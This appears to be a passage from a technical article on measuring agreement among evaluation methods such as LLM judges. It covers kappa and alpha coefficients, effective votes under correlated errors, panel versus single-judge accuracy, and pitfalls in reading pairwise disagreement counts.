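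Gorbett and colleagues found a similar result in 15 open-weight models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activations whether the model treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes classified as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

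Im's database comparison and judge are an extreme example of the same point. Their errors were nearly independent, with an estimated double-fault rate on correct handling of 8.0%, against about 7.6% expected under independence. But the judge was wrong so often that its verdicts were of little use.

A team can't count double faults from a verdict table, because they look the same as correct agreement. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial remedy that needs no labels. They ask both models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The share of pairs where this happens is a lower bound on the share of false claims that both models accept. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and models trained to be consistent make mostly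 that kind of error.

Shared errors also limit how much escalating from one model to another can help. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two inexpensive models that return only a probability for each permitted answer, without written reasoning. They expected these models to make different mistakes from LLM judges because their designs differ. But when one of them, Jev, was confidently wrong, three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5%.

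Some of these shared errors may come from problems with the reference standard. Where several people had rated each item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about, so the judges may sometimes have agreed on a defensible answer. But the judges also agreed on wrong answers to items where the human raters were unanimous.

Rao and Callison-Burch then simulated a cascade, in which the cheap model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to an LLM judge. They set the confidence threshold using the correct answers, which makes the cascades look better than they would in practice. Even so, with the cheaper LLM judges as the second stage, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. Cascades did often cut the cost by more than half, so escalating to another language model can be worthwhile for the savings even if it adds little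 accuracy.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, extends the perfect chooser's limit to any number of models. A vote, cascade or automatic selector that returns one of the models' answers can be right only on questions that at least one model gets right. On a mixture of standard benchmarks, the best of 15 models was right on 92.3% of questions, and a perfect chooser would have been right on 96.7%. Chen trained three programs to predict which model to trust on each question. The best program achieved about 9% of the possible gain, with a confidence interval that included zero, and the other two did worse than always using the best model. A language model given a description of each model's strengths chose the best single model every time. Chen attributes these results to the text of a question containing little information about which model will be right when the strongest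 models disagree.

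## How is agreement among three or more methods measured, and what is it worth?

With three or more methods, the best starting point is a table of vote patterns, which counts how many cases received each combination of verdicts. For methods A, B and C on the ten cases in the first section, five patterns occur:

| A | B | C | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | pass | 5 |
| fail | pass | pass | 2 |
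| pass | fail | pass | 1 |
| fail | fail | pass | 1 |
| fail | fail | fail | 1 |

This table records everything about the verdicts except which case each pattern came from. Readers can compute the pairwise disagreement counts from it, but they generally can't reconstruct the table from those counts. Its drawback is size, because three pass/fail methods have 8 possible patterns and eight methods have 256.

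The simplest summary of agreement in a larger panel is the share of cases on which all methods agree, here 6 of 10. This share usually falls as methods are added, so it can't be compared between panels of different sizes. Three independent methods that each pass 90% of cases all agree on 73% of them, while nine such methods all agree on 39%.

Counting the splits gives more detail. Five cases split 3–0 in favour of passing, three split 2–1, one splits 1–2 and one splits 0–3. Some studies convert each split into its entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of methods giving a particular verdict. Entropy is 0 when all methods agree and 0.92 bits for a 2–1 split, so the ten cases average 0.37 bits. Entropy adds no information to the split when there are two possible verdicts, but with three it distinguishes a 5–4–0 vote (0.99 bits) from a 5–2–2 vote (1.44 bits).

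All of these summaries leave out which method disagreed with the others. Suppose that B and C had agreed on every case and A had differed from them on all four disputed ones. The splits, the entropy and the share of unanimous cases could all be the same as they are now, even though C would duplicate B.

Vote patterns can also show whether a different voting rule would help. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines panels of three LLM judges that check claims against sometimes contradictory evidence. In 27 cases, the panel ruled for one side when it should have reported a conflict. In 14 of them, all three judges made the same mistake, so no voting rule could have corrected it. In the other 13, one judge reported the conflict but was outvoted. A rule that picks a side only when no judge reports a conflict found 89% of the conflicts, but it lowered accuracy by 11 points on claims that the evidence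 clearly supported or refuted.

### Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Two coefficients extend the idea of kappa to any number of methods. Fleiss' kappa, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, has the familiar form:

Fleiss' kappa = (P − E) / (1 − E)

P is the share of matching pairs among the verdicts on each case, averaged over cases. A unanimous case scores 1. A case that splits 2–1 scores 1/3, because only one of its three pairs matches. For the ten cases, P = (6 × 1 + 4 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.733.

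E is the agreement expected by chance, calculated from the pooled pass rate. The three methods gave 22 passes in 30 verdicts, so the rate is 0.733 (equal to P only by coincidence) and E = 0.733² + 0.267² = 0.609. Fleiss' kappa is therefore (0.733 − 0.609) / (1 − 0.609) = 0.32.

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

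Dₒ is the observed disagreement, 1 − 0.733 = 0.267. Dₑ is the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from all 30 would differ, which is 2 × 22 × 8 / (30 × 29) = 0.405. Alpha is 1 − 0.267/0.405 = 0.34.

The two coefficients differ here only in how they calculate chance agreement. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) explains that Fleiss' kappa treats the sample as infinite, while alpha uses the actual number of verdicts. With a complete table of n verdicts, alpha exceeds Fleiss' kappa by (1 − kappa)/n. The difference is 0.02 here but would be about 0.0002 with 1,000 cases and three methods, so the choice of coefficient hardly matters for a large, complete table.

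Both coefficients treat the methods as interchangeable, so differences in strictness count fully as disagreement. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes that Fleiss' kappa assumes raters drawn at random from a larger group. That assumption suits a pool of human reviewers better than a keyword rule, a database check and an LLM judge. Conger's kappa, which generalises Cohen's, instead calculates chance agreement from each method's own pass rate. For the ten cases it gives 0.344, compared with 0.318 for Fleiss' kappa, and the gap would be wider if the pass rates differed more. Neither treatment is wrong, but readers need the separate pass rates to interpret either value.

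Neither coefficient shows whether one method duplicates another. Both depend only on how each case splits, so they would still be 0.32 and 0.34 if B and C always agreed and only A ever differed. A table of pairwise kappas beside the overall figure shows the duplication.

### Missing verdicts

LLM judges sometimes return an unreadable answer, and human reviewers often see only part of the test set. Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of verdicts on every case, so evaluators usually drop incomplete cases. Krippendorff's alpha keeps all cases with at least two verdicts and weights each by its number of verdicts.

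If C's verdict on case 1 were missing, alpha would still include A and B's agreement on that case and would fall from 0.34 to 0.33. Fleiss' kappa would exclude the whole case and fall from 0.32 to 0.29.

Zapf and colleagues tested this on a larger scale by deleting verdicts at random from simulated data. With half the verdicts deleted, alpha was within 1% of the true value on average, while Fleiss' kappa was off by 24% to 26%. Fleiss' kappa uses only complete cases, and with five raters and half the verdicts missing, only about 3 cases in 100 are complete.

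Alpha's advantage depends on verdicts being missing at random. If the missing verdict were C's on case 10, where C alone disagreed, alpha would rise from 0.34 to 0.50. A judge whose failures to answer fall mostly on difficult cases can make a panel look more consistent than it is, and no coefficient corrects for that.

Zapf and colleagues found that the standard formula for Fleiss' kappa gives confidence intervals that are too narrow. Krippendorff's own resampling procedure for alpha gave 95% intervals that contained the true value only about 60% of the time in the typical scenario. Resampling whole cases, with each case's verdicts kept together, gave intervals that contained the true value close to 95% of the time for both coefficients.

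### Scores that differ by degree

Many judges return a score, and a difference between 7 and 8 usually matters less than one between 2 and 8. Suppose two judges score six answers from 1 to 10:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Judge Y | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Difference (Y − X) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The judges never give the same score, so ordinary kappa is −0.13. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

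weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty is usually the difference between the scores or its square. Squared differences here average 2.5, compared with 7.83 if the judges' scores were paired at random, so weighted kappa is 0.68. Squaring gives one-point differences little weight, so a panel can appear to agree well even when a one-point difference decides whether an answer passes. Evaluators should therefore choose the penalty before they know the results.

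Krippendorff's alpha handles graded scores in the same way, with a distance function in place of match or mismatch, and works for any number of judges. The same scores for the six answers give an alpha of −0.12 when treated as unrelated labels and 0.66 with squared distance, so a reported alpha means little unless its distance function is also reported.

The correlation between X and Y is 0.96, although Y is higher every time. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line, so it is unaffected by a constant gap or a difference in scale. It also tends to be higher when the cases vary more in quality, even if the differences between the judges stay the same size.

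*Judge's Verdict* (2025) shows that the distinction between correlation and agreement matters in practice. It tested 54 LLM judges, and 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 of those 36 reached the study's top tier when it compared their kappa with the agreement among humans.

For continuous scores, the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman recommended plotting the difference between two methods' scores against the average of the two scores, with one point per case. The plot also shows the mean difference and the limits of agreement, which are the mean difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. If the differences are roughly normal, about 95% of them fall within the limits. For X and Y, the mean difference is 1.5 and the limits are about 0.4 and 2.6, although six answers are far too few for a reliable estimate.

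The plot is useful because its results are in the units of the score. A team can see that subtracting 1.5 points from Y's scores would leave differences of only half a point. If the plot sloped, the gap would depend on the quality of the answer, and subtracting a constant wouldn't be enough.

### When experts disagree on scores but may agree on the best cases

In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) had experts score about 300 AI-generated product ideas on six qualities, such as technical validity and market size. Alpha was often close to zero and sometimes negative. For ideas about language technology, it ranged from −0.23 (whether users need the product) to 0.48 (market size).

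The experts differed considerably in their average scores, as X and Y do, so Hirota and colleagues also asked whether pairs of experts favoured the same ideas. They listed the ideas that each expert scored above that expert's own median. For each pair of experts, they then divided the number of ideas on both lists by the number on at least one. This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, was higher than alpha in many settings. They conclude that experts share some sense of which ideas are strong even when they disagree on exact scores.

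That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the improvement because Jaccard similarity isn't corrected for chance. Two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would have a similarity of about 0.33 and an alpha of about 0, so an alpha of 0.05 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.35 could both mean almost no agreement beyond chance.

The way scores were collected may also have lowered alpha. An expert who found an idea too vague didn't score it on the remaining qualities, so the missing scores aren't random, and the ideas that were scored on those qualities are probably more alike. Alpha is a relative measure, so it falls when the cases vary less, even if the experts' scores differ by as much as before.

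The study's LLM judges provide better evidence that the experts have stable standards. A judge that saw an expert's earlier scores usually predicted that expert's new scores better than a judge that saw other experts' scores. If the disagreement were only noise, it shouldn't matter whose scores the judge saw. Averaging the experts' scores would therefore discard real differences in opinion.

### Nine judges worth two votes

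None of these coefficients shows whether a panel is accurate, since judges can also agree on the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared mistakes reduce the value of a panel of LLM judges. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli used the most common label as the reference standard.

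The calculation has three steps:

1. For each judge, mark every case as right (0) or wrong (1).
2. Calculate the correlation between these marks for each of the 36 pairs of judges, and take the average.
3. Convert the average correlation into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean error correlation)

Here k is the number of judges. The second section used the same formula to convert repeated runs of a task into independent rows. If k measurements are equally noisy and every pair has the same correlation, the formula gives the number of independent measurements whose average would be as precise as theirs. A panel therefore counts as k independent votes when the correlation is 0 and as one vote when it is 1.

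The mean correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Five judges had 1.96 effective votes on average.

The vote patterns also show that the judges tended to err on the same cases. All nine were right on 290 cases and wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, with an average error rate of about 32%, all nine would have been right on about 29 cases and wrong on almost none.

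Kohli then simulated judges with the same error patterns who voted independently. The simulation allowed for some cases being harder, by estimating each judge's errors separately for three levels of human disagreement. It reflects the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, an early form of the result that Hansen and Salamon proved for classifiers with independent errors. The simulated majority was right on 94.0% of cases, compared with 72.0% for the real one. Kohli repeated the study on two similar datasets, SNLI and AlphaNLI, and on RewardBench, where the judges pick the better of two answers:

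| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority of nine judges | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Best stable weighting method | 72.2% | 77.7% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three datasets. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature left the panel's effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

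All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI cases and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent judges would be expected to be right on 99.99%. Unanimous verdicts were still more accurate than split ones, where the majority was right on only 63.1% of cases. But accepting every unanimous verdict without review would have meant accepting 29 errors.

The judges' alpha on MNLI was 0.55, below the 0.667 that social scientists commonly treat as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. The judges disagreed often but also shared many errors, so a low alpha is not evidence that a panel's mistakes are independent.

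### How much of the loss comes from the judges?

Nine effective votes is too high a benchmark for the judges' 2.18. Even people who never consult each other make correlated errors, because many competent people will miss the majority label on an ambiguous case. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each case and found that they were worth 5.79 effective votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. By the same formula, nine human labels would be worth about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9, which are fairer benchmarks for the judges' 2.18, 2.35 and 2.48.

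The remaining gap is large, and ambiguity doesn't explain it. On the 179 MNLI cases where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges had only 2.67 effective votes.

Kohli also tested better ways of combining the votes, including Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the verdicts alone, and a method that weights judges by their accuracy. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real majority vote and the majority vote of simulated independent judges. A method that weights judges by their error correlations closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI. Kohli concludes that the problem is the correlation between judges rather than the method of combining their votes.

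The table only partly supports that conclusion. Using the best judge alone would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. The panel's verdicts therefore contained information that the weighting methods did not use. Identifying the best judge requires labelled cases, but so does weighting judges by accuracy.

If a team has no labelled cases, a panel protects it from choosing a poor judge. On MNLI, the nine judges were right on 67.5% of cases on average, and their majority vote was right on 72.0%. Kohli's result is a stronger reason to label some cases and compare the judges than to give up panels where nobody can do that.

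### Would more or different judges help?

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the test with 32 models on samples from the same three sentence datasets. The panels had 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes, so more than tripling the number of judges barely changed the result.

Li and colleagues point out that a panel's value depends on what it is for. Effective votes treat each verdict as right or wrong, but a team may want to know how people's opinions divide. They therefore calculated how many randomly drawn human labels would come as close to the opinions of all 100 people as the panel's vote shares did. The results were 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 labels. They estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

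A third measure, based on how varied the judges' errors are, gave values between 4.2 and 6.5. Li and colleagues prove that a panel can become more varied by this measure while its vote shares move further from people's opinions, because the measure doesn't depend on how large the errors are.

The choice of models for a panel can matter a little. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five and seven most accurate models, then replaced one or two models in each with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The best replacements raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Some of that gain could be luck, because Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same 1,000 cases, where 0.1 points is a single case.

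Running one model several times is the least useful way to enlarge a panel. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes of the Qwen3 judges it tested. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are worth about 1.04 independent votes. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Kohli found that models from the same family were only 0.05 more correlated than models from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. The fact that judges come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they make different mistakes.

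Averaging scores has the same limit. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that the average of five judges came closer to human scores than one judge did. But where the judges all differed from human scores in the same way, adding judges only brought the average closer to the shared error.

### Does a panel beat its best member?

Several later studies support Kohli's conclusion that combining judges usually doesn't beat using the best single judge. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), where judges choose between AI answers that contain advertising, a majority of eight judges matched human preferences on 47.87% of one set of comparisons and 50.43% of another. The best single judge scored 48.14% and 50.32%. A small model trained on human preferences beat both, with 50.54% and 55.76%. Rao and Callison-Burch tried the median score of three or four judges on seven sets of graded answers, and it did not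 reliably beat the most accurate judge on any of them.

*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) explains why a majority vote rarely beats a group's best member. The study concerns models answering questions, but the arithmetic also applies to judges. In every possible group of three drawn from pools of 20 to 30 models, at least one weaker model was right on some question that the best one got wrong. Yet the majority vote beat the best model in only 9.95%, 4.68% and 0.61% of groups on the three benchmarks.

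Compared with the best of three models, a majority vote gains a case when the best model is wrong and the other two are right, and loses one when the best model is right and the other two are wrong. Losses were 2.7 to 3.9 times as common as gains. It is fairer to choose the best model on half the questions and test it on the other half, because a model may come first on one half by luck. The majority still won in only 16.2%, 12.8% and 3.4% of groups under this comparison.

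The main contrary result comes from *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon paper. It used seven models with three prompts each to check whether 12,726 product descriptions supported their labels, for example that a laptop stand is silver. The 21 judges had a mean error correlation of 0.36 and about 2.6 effective votes, similar to Kohli's. Yet the majority vote matched the final labels on 95.0% of products, and no single judge did better.

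The comparison favours the panel, however. Scarinci and colleagues accepted the label that came with the product, without human review, on the 11,310 products where the majority matched it. A single judge that disagreed with the majority on any of these was counted as wrong, even if it was right. An expert decided the label only for the 1,416 products where the majority rejected the original one, and agreed with the majority on 786 of them.

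Their audit of unanimous verdicts is more convincing. An expert checked 100 products on which all 21 judges had agreed and overturned none, so the true error rate is probably below 3%, compared with 9.1% in Kohli's study. The difference is probably due to the task, since whether a text mentions a silver finish usually has a clear answer, while people disagree about many of the pairs in MNLI.

At the other extreme, *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked LLM judges to predict which version of a product would win a real experiment with users. The kappa between judges with different models or prompts was three to four times their kappa with the experiment's results. Their consensus was easy to reproduce but was not evidence of which version would win. A team can check whether its own judges have this problem by comparing their kappa with one another to their kappa with a labelled sample.

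Some benchmarks justify a panel by showing that every member affects the result. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) removed each of its three judges in turn and found that the remaining two often tied, so the removed judge had cast the deciding vote. This shows that each judge changes the verdicts, but not that it improves them, because any judge that disagrees with the others will sometimes decide the vote, even one that answers at random.

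### What effective votes can miss

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) challenges the view that combining methods can't overcome shared errors. Its method assumes that scores reflect both an answer's quality and influences that many judges share, such as a preference for long answers. It estimates both from the scores alone and tries to remove the shared influences. On one dataset, it cut the average error by 26.8% compared with majority voting. Simply averaging the scores achieved most of that gain, and the method improved on simple averaging by 9%.

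On five of six pass/fail and preference datasets, one or the other of the method's two versions had the highest accuracy. Which version was better varied by dataset, and on three of them the other version did worse than majority voting. The judges were small models, and the method was compared with other ways of combining votes but not with the best single judge. It also usually assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share, which may be false when shared errors are most serious.

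A panel of judges can also become more accurate with almost no change in its number of effective votes. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven LLM judges decided whether 3,241 computer programs were correct. Replacing one randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of running 20% of each program's tests raised accuracy by 1.8 points but barely changed the number of effective votes (−0.04, with a confidence interval that included zero).

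Changing one vote can reverse the majority only when the votes split 4–3. The new evidence could therefore affect only the 16.2% of cases with that split, where it raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Always replacing a vote on the majority side worked better, raising overall accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%.

However, the partial test run alone was right on 87.6% of programs, more than any of these panels. It had an advantage because the reference standard was the full set of tests, so a correct program could never fail the partial run. Under that voting rule, running the extra check only on narrow splits saves effort and gives the same results as running it on every case. But 370 of the panel's 569 errors were on cases with wider margins, where replacing one vote could not change the result, so those errors remain.

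## What goes wrong in reading pairwise disagreement counts?

Studies of several methods often publish a grid of pairwise disagreement counts, in which each entry compares two columns of the verdict table. People misread the grid when they treat its entries as separate groups of cases or as separate pieces of evidence.

### Adding the counts

If m of k pass/fail methods pass a case, each of those m differs from each of the other k − m, so the case adds m(k − m) to the sum of the pairwise counts. With three methods, every disputed case splits 2–1 and adds 2. In the ten-case table, the counts are 3 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 2 for B and C. They sum to 8, although only 4 cases are disputed.

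In Im's study of customer-service agents, the database comparison and the judge disagreed on 43.8% of runs, the comparison and the small rule on 23.9%, and the judge and the rule on 21.8%. The three methods did not all agree on 44.7% of runs, which is half the sum of these figures and matches the published vote patterns. Adding the figures without halving the total gives 89.5%, which wrongly suggests that the three methods hardly ever agree.

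With more than three methods, no single divisor works, because an even split adds more than a lopsided one:

| Methods | Least a disputed case adds | Most a disputed case adds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 7 | 16 |
| 9 | 8 | 20 |

The eight safety evaluators that Wan and colleagues compared disagreed on 112 of 1,040 responses. The sum of their 28 pairwise disagreement counts must therefore be between 784 and 1,792, so it could exceed the number of responses in the study.

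### Recovering the vote patterns from three counts

For three pass/fail methods, the pairwise counts do show how often each method was the lone dissenter. A and B differ only on cases where A is alone or B is alone, and the same holds for the other pairs. If a, b and c are the numbers of cases on which each method is alone, then

dAB = a + b, dAC = a + c, dBC = b + c

and solving for a gives

a = (dAB + dAC − dBC) / 2

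In the ten-case table, A is alone on (3 + 3 − 2)/2 = 2 cases, which are cases 7 and 8. B and C are each alone on one. The formula gives these results for Im's three methods:

| Lone dissenter | Calculation | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Database comparison | (43.8 + 23.9 − 21.8) / 2 | 23.0% |
| Judge | (43.8 + 21.8 − 23.9) / 2 | 20.9% |
| Small rule | (23.9 + 21.8 − 43.8) / 2 | 0.9% |

The published patterns are consistent with the pairwise counts. In 23.0% of runs, only the comparison gave a fail, and in 20.1%, only the judge gave a pass. The judge was also the lone dissenter in another 0.8% of runs, which only it failed. That share matches the 17 runs (0.8%) that the comparison passed and the judge failed.

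The formula can also be used to check for errors. The three counts must add up to an even number, and the number of cases on which a method is alone cannot be negative. If either condition fails, someone has miscounted, the pairs cover different cases, or the methods can return more than two verdicts.

### What the counts leave out

Pairwise disagreement counts don't show which method passed a case and which failed it. Reversing every verdict on a case leaves all the counts unchanged, so the 20.9% would be the same whether the judge was alone in passing those runs or alone in failing them.

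Pass rates can often supply the direction. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* uses three LLM judges to decide whether an AI system's answer contains each of a list of required statements:

| Judge | Pass rate | Alone against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.5% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 53.6% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.7% | 12.4% |

The last column comes from the published disagreement rates, which are 11.1% for Claude and GPT-5.4, 14.0% for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and 22.0% for Claude and Gemini. Claude's pass rate is 21.8 points above Gemini's, and the two differ on 22.0% of statements, so in nearly all of those cases Claude passed the statement and Gemini failed it. When Claude disagrees with both other models, it has therefore nearly always passed a statement they failed, and when Gemini disagrees with both, it has nearly always failed a statement they passed.

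The paper keeps all three judges because any two of them often tie, but this is no argument against using a single judge, which can't tie. The panel's majority differs from GPT-5.4 only when both other judges disagree with it, so GPT-5.4 by itself would have returned the panel's verdict on about 98.4% of statements. The other two judges mostly cancel each other out, since one is more lenient than GPT-5.4 and the other is stricter.

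Even the full two-by-two table for every pair leaves something undetermined. Fontana, Perrone and Rapallo (2026), in *Characterization of multi-way binary tables with uniform margins and fixed correlations*, describe all the joint tables that are compatible with given pairwise tables. Below are the two extremes from one of their examples, with the three variables treated as methods that flag cases:

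| A | B | C | One extreme | Other extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flag | flag | flag | 10% | 0% |
| flag | flag | no | 10% | 20% |
| flag | no | flag | 0% | 10% |
| no | flag | flag | 15% | 25% |
| flag | no | no | 15% | 5% |
| no | flag | no | 35% | 25% |
| no | no | flag | 10% | 0% |
| no | no | no | 5% | 15% |

Both versions have the same three flag rates and the same two-by-two table for every pair. A team that rejects a case when all three methods flag it would reject one case in ten in the first version and none in the second.

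Pairwise figures don't fully determine a joint table, so statistical software that builds one from them has to make an assumption, usually that the association between two raters is the same whatever the third rater decides. Fontana and colleagues test this assumption on data in which three raters classed the responses of 164 patients as negative or not. By their counts, the odds ratio between the second and third raters is about 32 when the first rater chose "negative" and about 11 otherwise.

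### Four methods, or three possible verdicts

With four methods, the counts may not even show how many cases are disputed. Consider these two sets of cases:

| Set | Case | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dissenter each | 1 | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| | 2 | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| | 3 | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| | 4 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Two against two | 1 | fail | fail | pass | pass |
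| | 2 | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| | 3 | fail | pass | pass | fail |

Every pair of methods differs on exactly 2 cases in both sets, but the upper set has four disputed cases, each with a clear majority, and the lower set has three, all tied.

Suppose four methods are tied two against two on three cases, with each case splitting them differently. Replacing these cases with four lone dissents, one by each method, adds one disputed case but leaves all the pairwise disagreement counts unchanged. If every pair differs on 20 cases, the number of disputed cases can therefore be anything from 30 to 40. Geometers know this as an identity between "cut metrics", in which two points are at distance 1 if a split separates them and 0 otherwise. *The truncated octahedron minimizes surface area among parallelohedra of equal volume* (2026) uses the identity to swap one kind of split for the other without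 changing any distance.

Pairwise counts leave much more undetermined as the number of methods grows. *Data mining for cones of metrics, quasi-metrics, hemi-metrics and super-metrics* gives 2^(k−1) − 1 ways to split k points into two groups, compared with k(k − 1)/2 pairwise distances. Four methods have 7 possible splits and 6 counts, and nine methods have 255 splits and 36 counts. Mathematicians call a set of distances "rigid" if only one combination of splits can produce it. *Tail-dependence, exceedance sets, and metric embeddings* (2022) discusses this property. Counts from three pass/fail methods are always rigid, but counts from four or more are rigid only in special cases, such as when two of four methods never disagree.

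A third possible verdict, such as "unsure" or "tie", causes the same problem with only three methods. Suppose that on each of two cases, A says pass, B says fail and C says unsure, so every pair differs on 2 cases. The counts would be the same if there were three disputed cases and each method were the lone dissenter on one. The recovery formula would give three disputed cases with a majority on each, when there might be only two and no majority on either. With three verdicts, the share of disputed cases lies between a third and a half of the sum of the pairwise rates.

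### Pairwise counts are not independent evidence

If A and C give different verdicts on a case, B must differ from at least one of them. The count for A and C therefore can't exceed the other two counts combined:

dAC ≤ dAB + dBC

Disagreement rates obey the triangle inequality, however many verdicts are possible, so dAC is at most the sum of dAB and dBC and at least the difference between them. If A differs from B on 40% of cases and B differs from C on 5%, then A and C must differ on at least 35%. Seeing both 40% and 35% in the grid is therefore not evidence of two separate problems with A.

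One odd method affects every pair it belongs to, which is k − 1 pairs in a panel of k methods. If four methods always agree and a fifth often differs from them, 4 of the 10 entries in the grid will be high, and the panel may seem to disagree widely. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) found this pattern among human annotators. A new annotator's agreement with two returning annotators, measured by AC1, was only 0.08 and 0.11. The new annotator saw stigma in 66.7% of items, and the returning annotators saw it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Two of the three pairs had low agreement, and the new annotator's lower threshold can explain most of the disagreement in both.

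The same inequality gives a lower limit on how often Young's keyword patterns and judge disagree. The judge differs from the pipeline on 26.9% of traces and the patterns differ from the pipeline on about 8.2%, so the patterns and the judge must differ on at least about 18.7%, although their overall rates are only 4.7 points apart.

Young says those two rates are close because the judge rejected traces that the pipeline's language models added. The disagreement would be as low as 18.7% only if the judge had rejected all of those traces.

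### Methods that share a component

Young's patterns and pipeline agree partly because the pipeline keeps all the patterns' matches. The two can differ only on the 25.6% of traces that the patterns don't match. The pipeline's language models reversed the patterns' result on about a third of those, or 8.2% of all traces. The overall agreement of about 92% therefore shows mainly that the patterns match most traces.

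Im's small rule and database comparison share information in a less obvious way, because the one fact the rule needs about each task comes from the same benchmark answers that the comparison uses. If the rule fails a run because the agent made a forbidden change or skipped a required one, the comparison should fail it too. In the published counts, the comparison and the judge both passed 1,136 runs (52.6%), the same share that all three methods passed, so the rule was almost never alone in failing a run. A failure from the rule helps identify the kind of error but adds almost no confirmation that the run failed.

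The two versions of Im's judge, with and without the policy, use the same model and otherwise the same prompt, so their identical verdicts on the 11 forbidden changes are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The best way to handle a shared component is to calculate agreement only on cases where the methods could have differed, and to count near-copies as one vote.

### Pairs scored on different cases

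When some verdicts are missing and each pairwise rate uses only the cases both methods completed, the rates in the grid are based on different sets of cases.

Suppose that A and C judge 100 cases and B refuses the 20 hardest. A and C differ on 4 of the 80 easier cases and 16 of the hard ones. B differs from A on 2 of the easier cases and from C on 2 others. The grid then has these entries:

| Pair | Cases both judged | Disagreement | Disagreement on the shared 80 |
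|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| B and C | 80 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| A and C | 100 | 20% | 5% |

B appears to agree closely with the other methods only because it avoided the hard cases. The grid breaks the triangle inequality, since 20% is more than 2.5% + 2.5%, and the recovery formula gives −7.5% for the share of cases on which B was alone. A violation like this proves that the pairs don't share the same cases, but grids with smaller differences in coverage will often pass the check.

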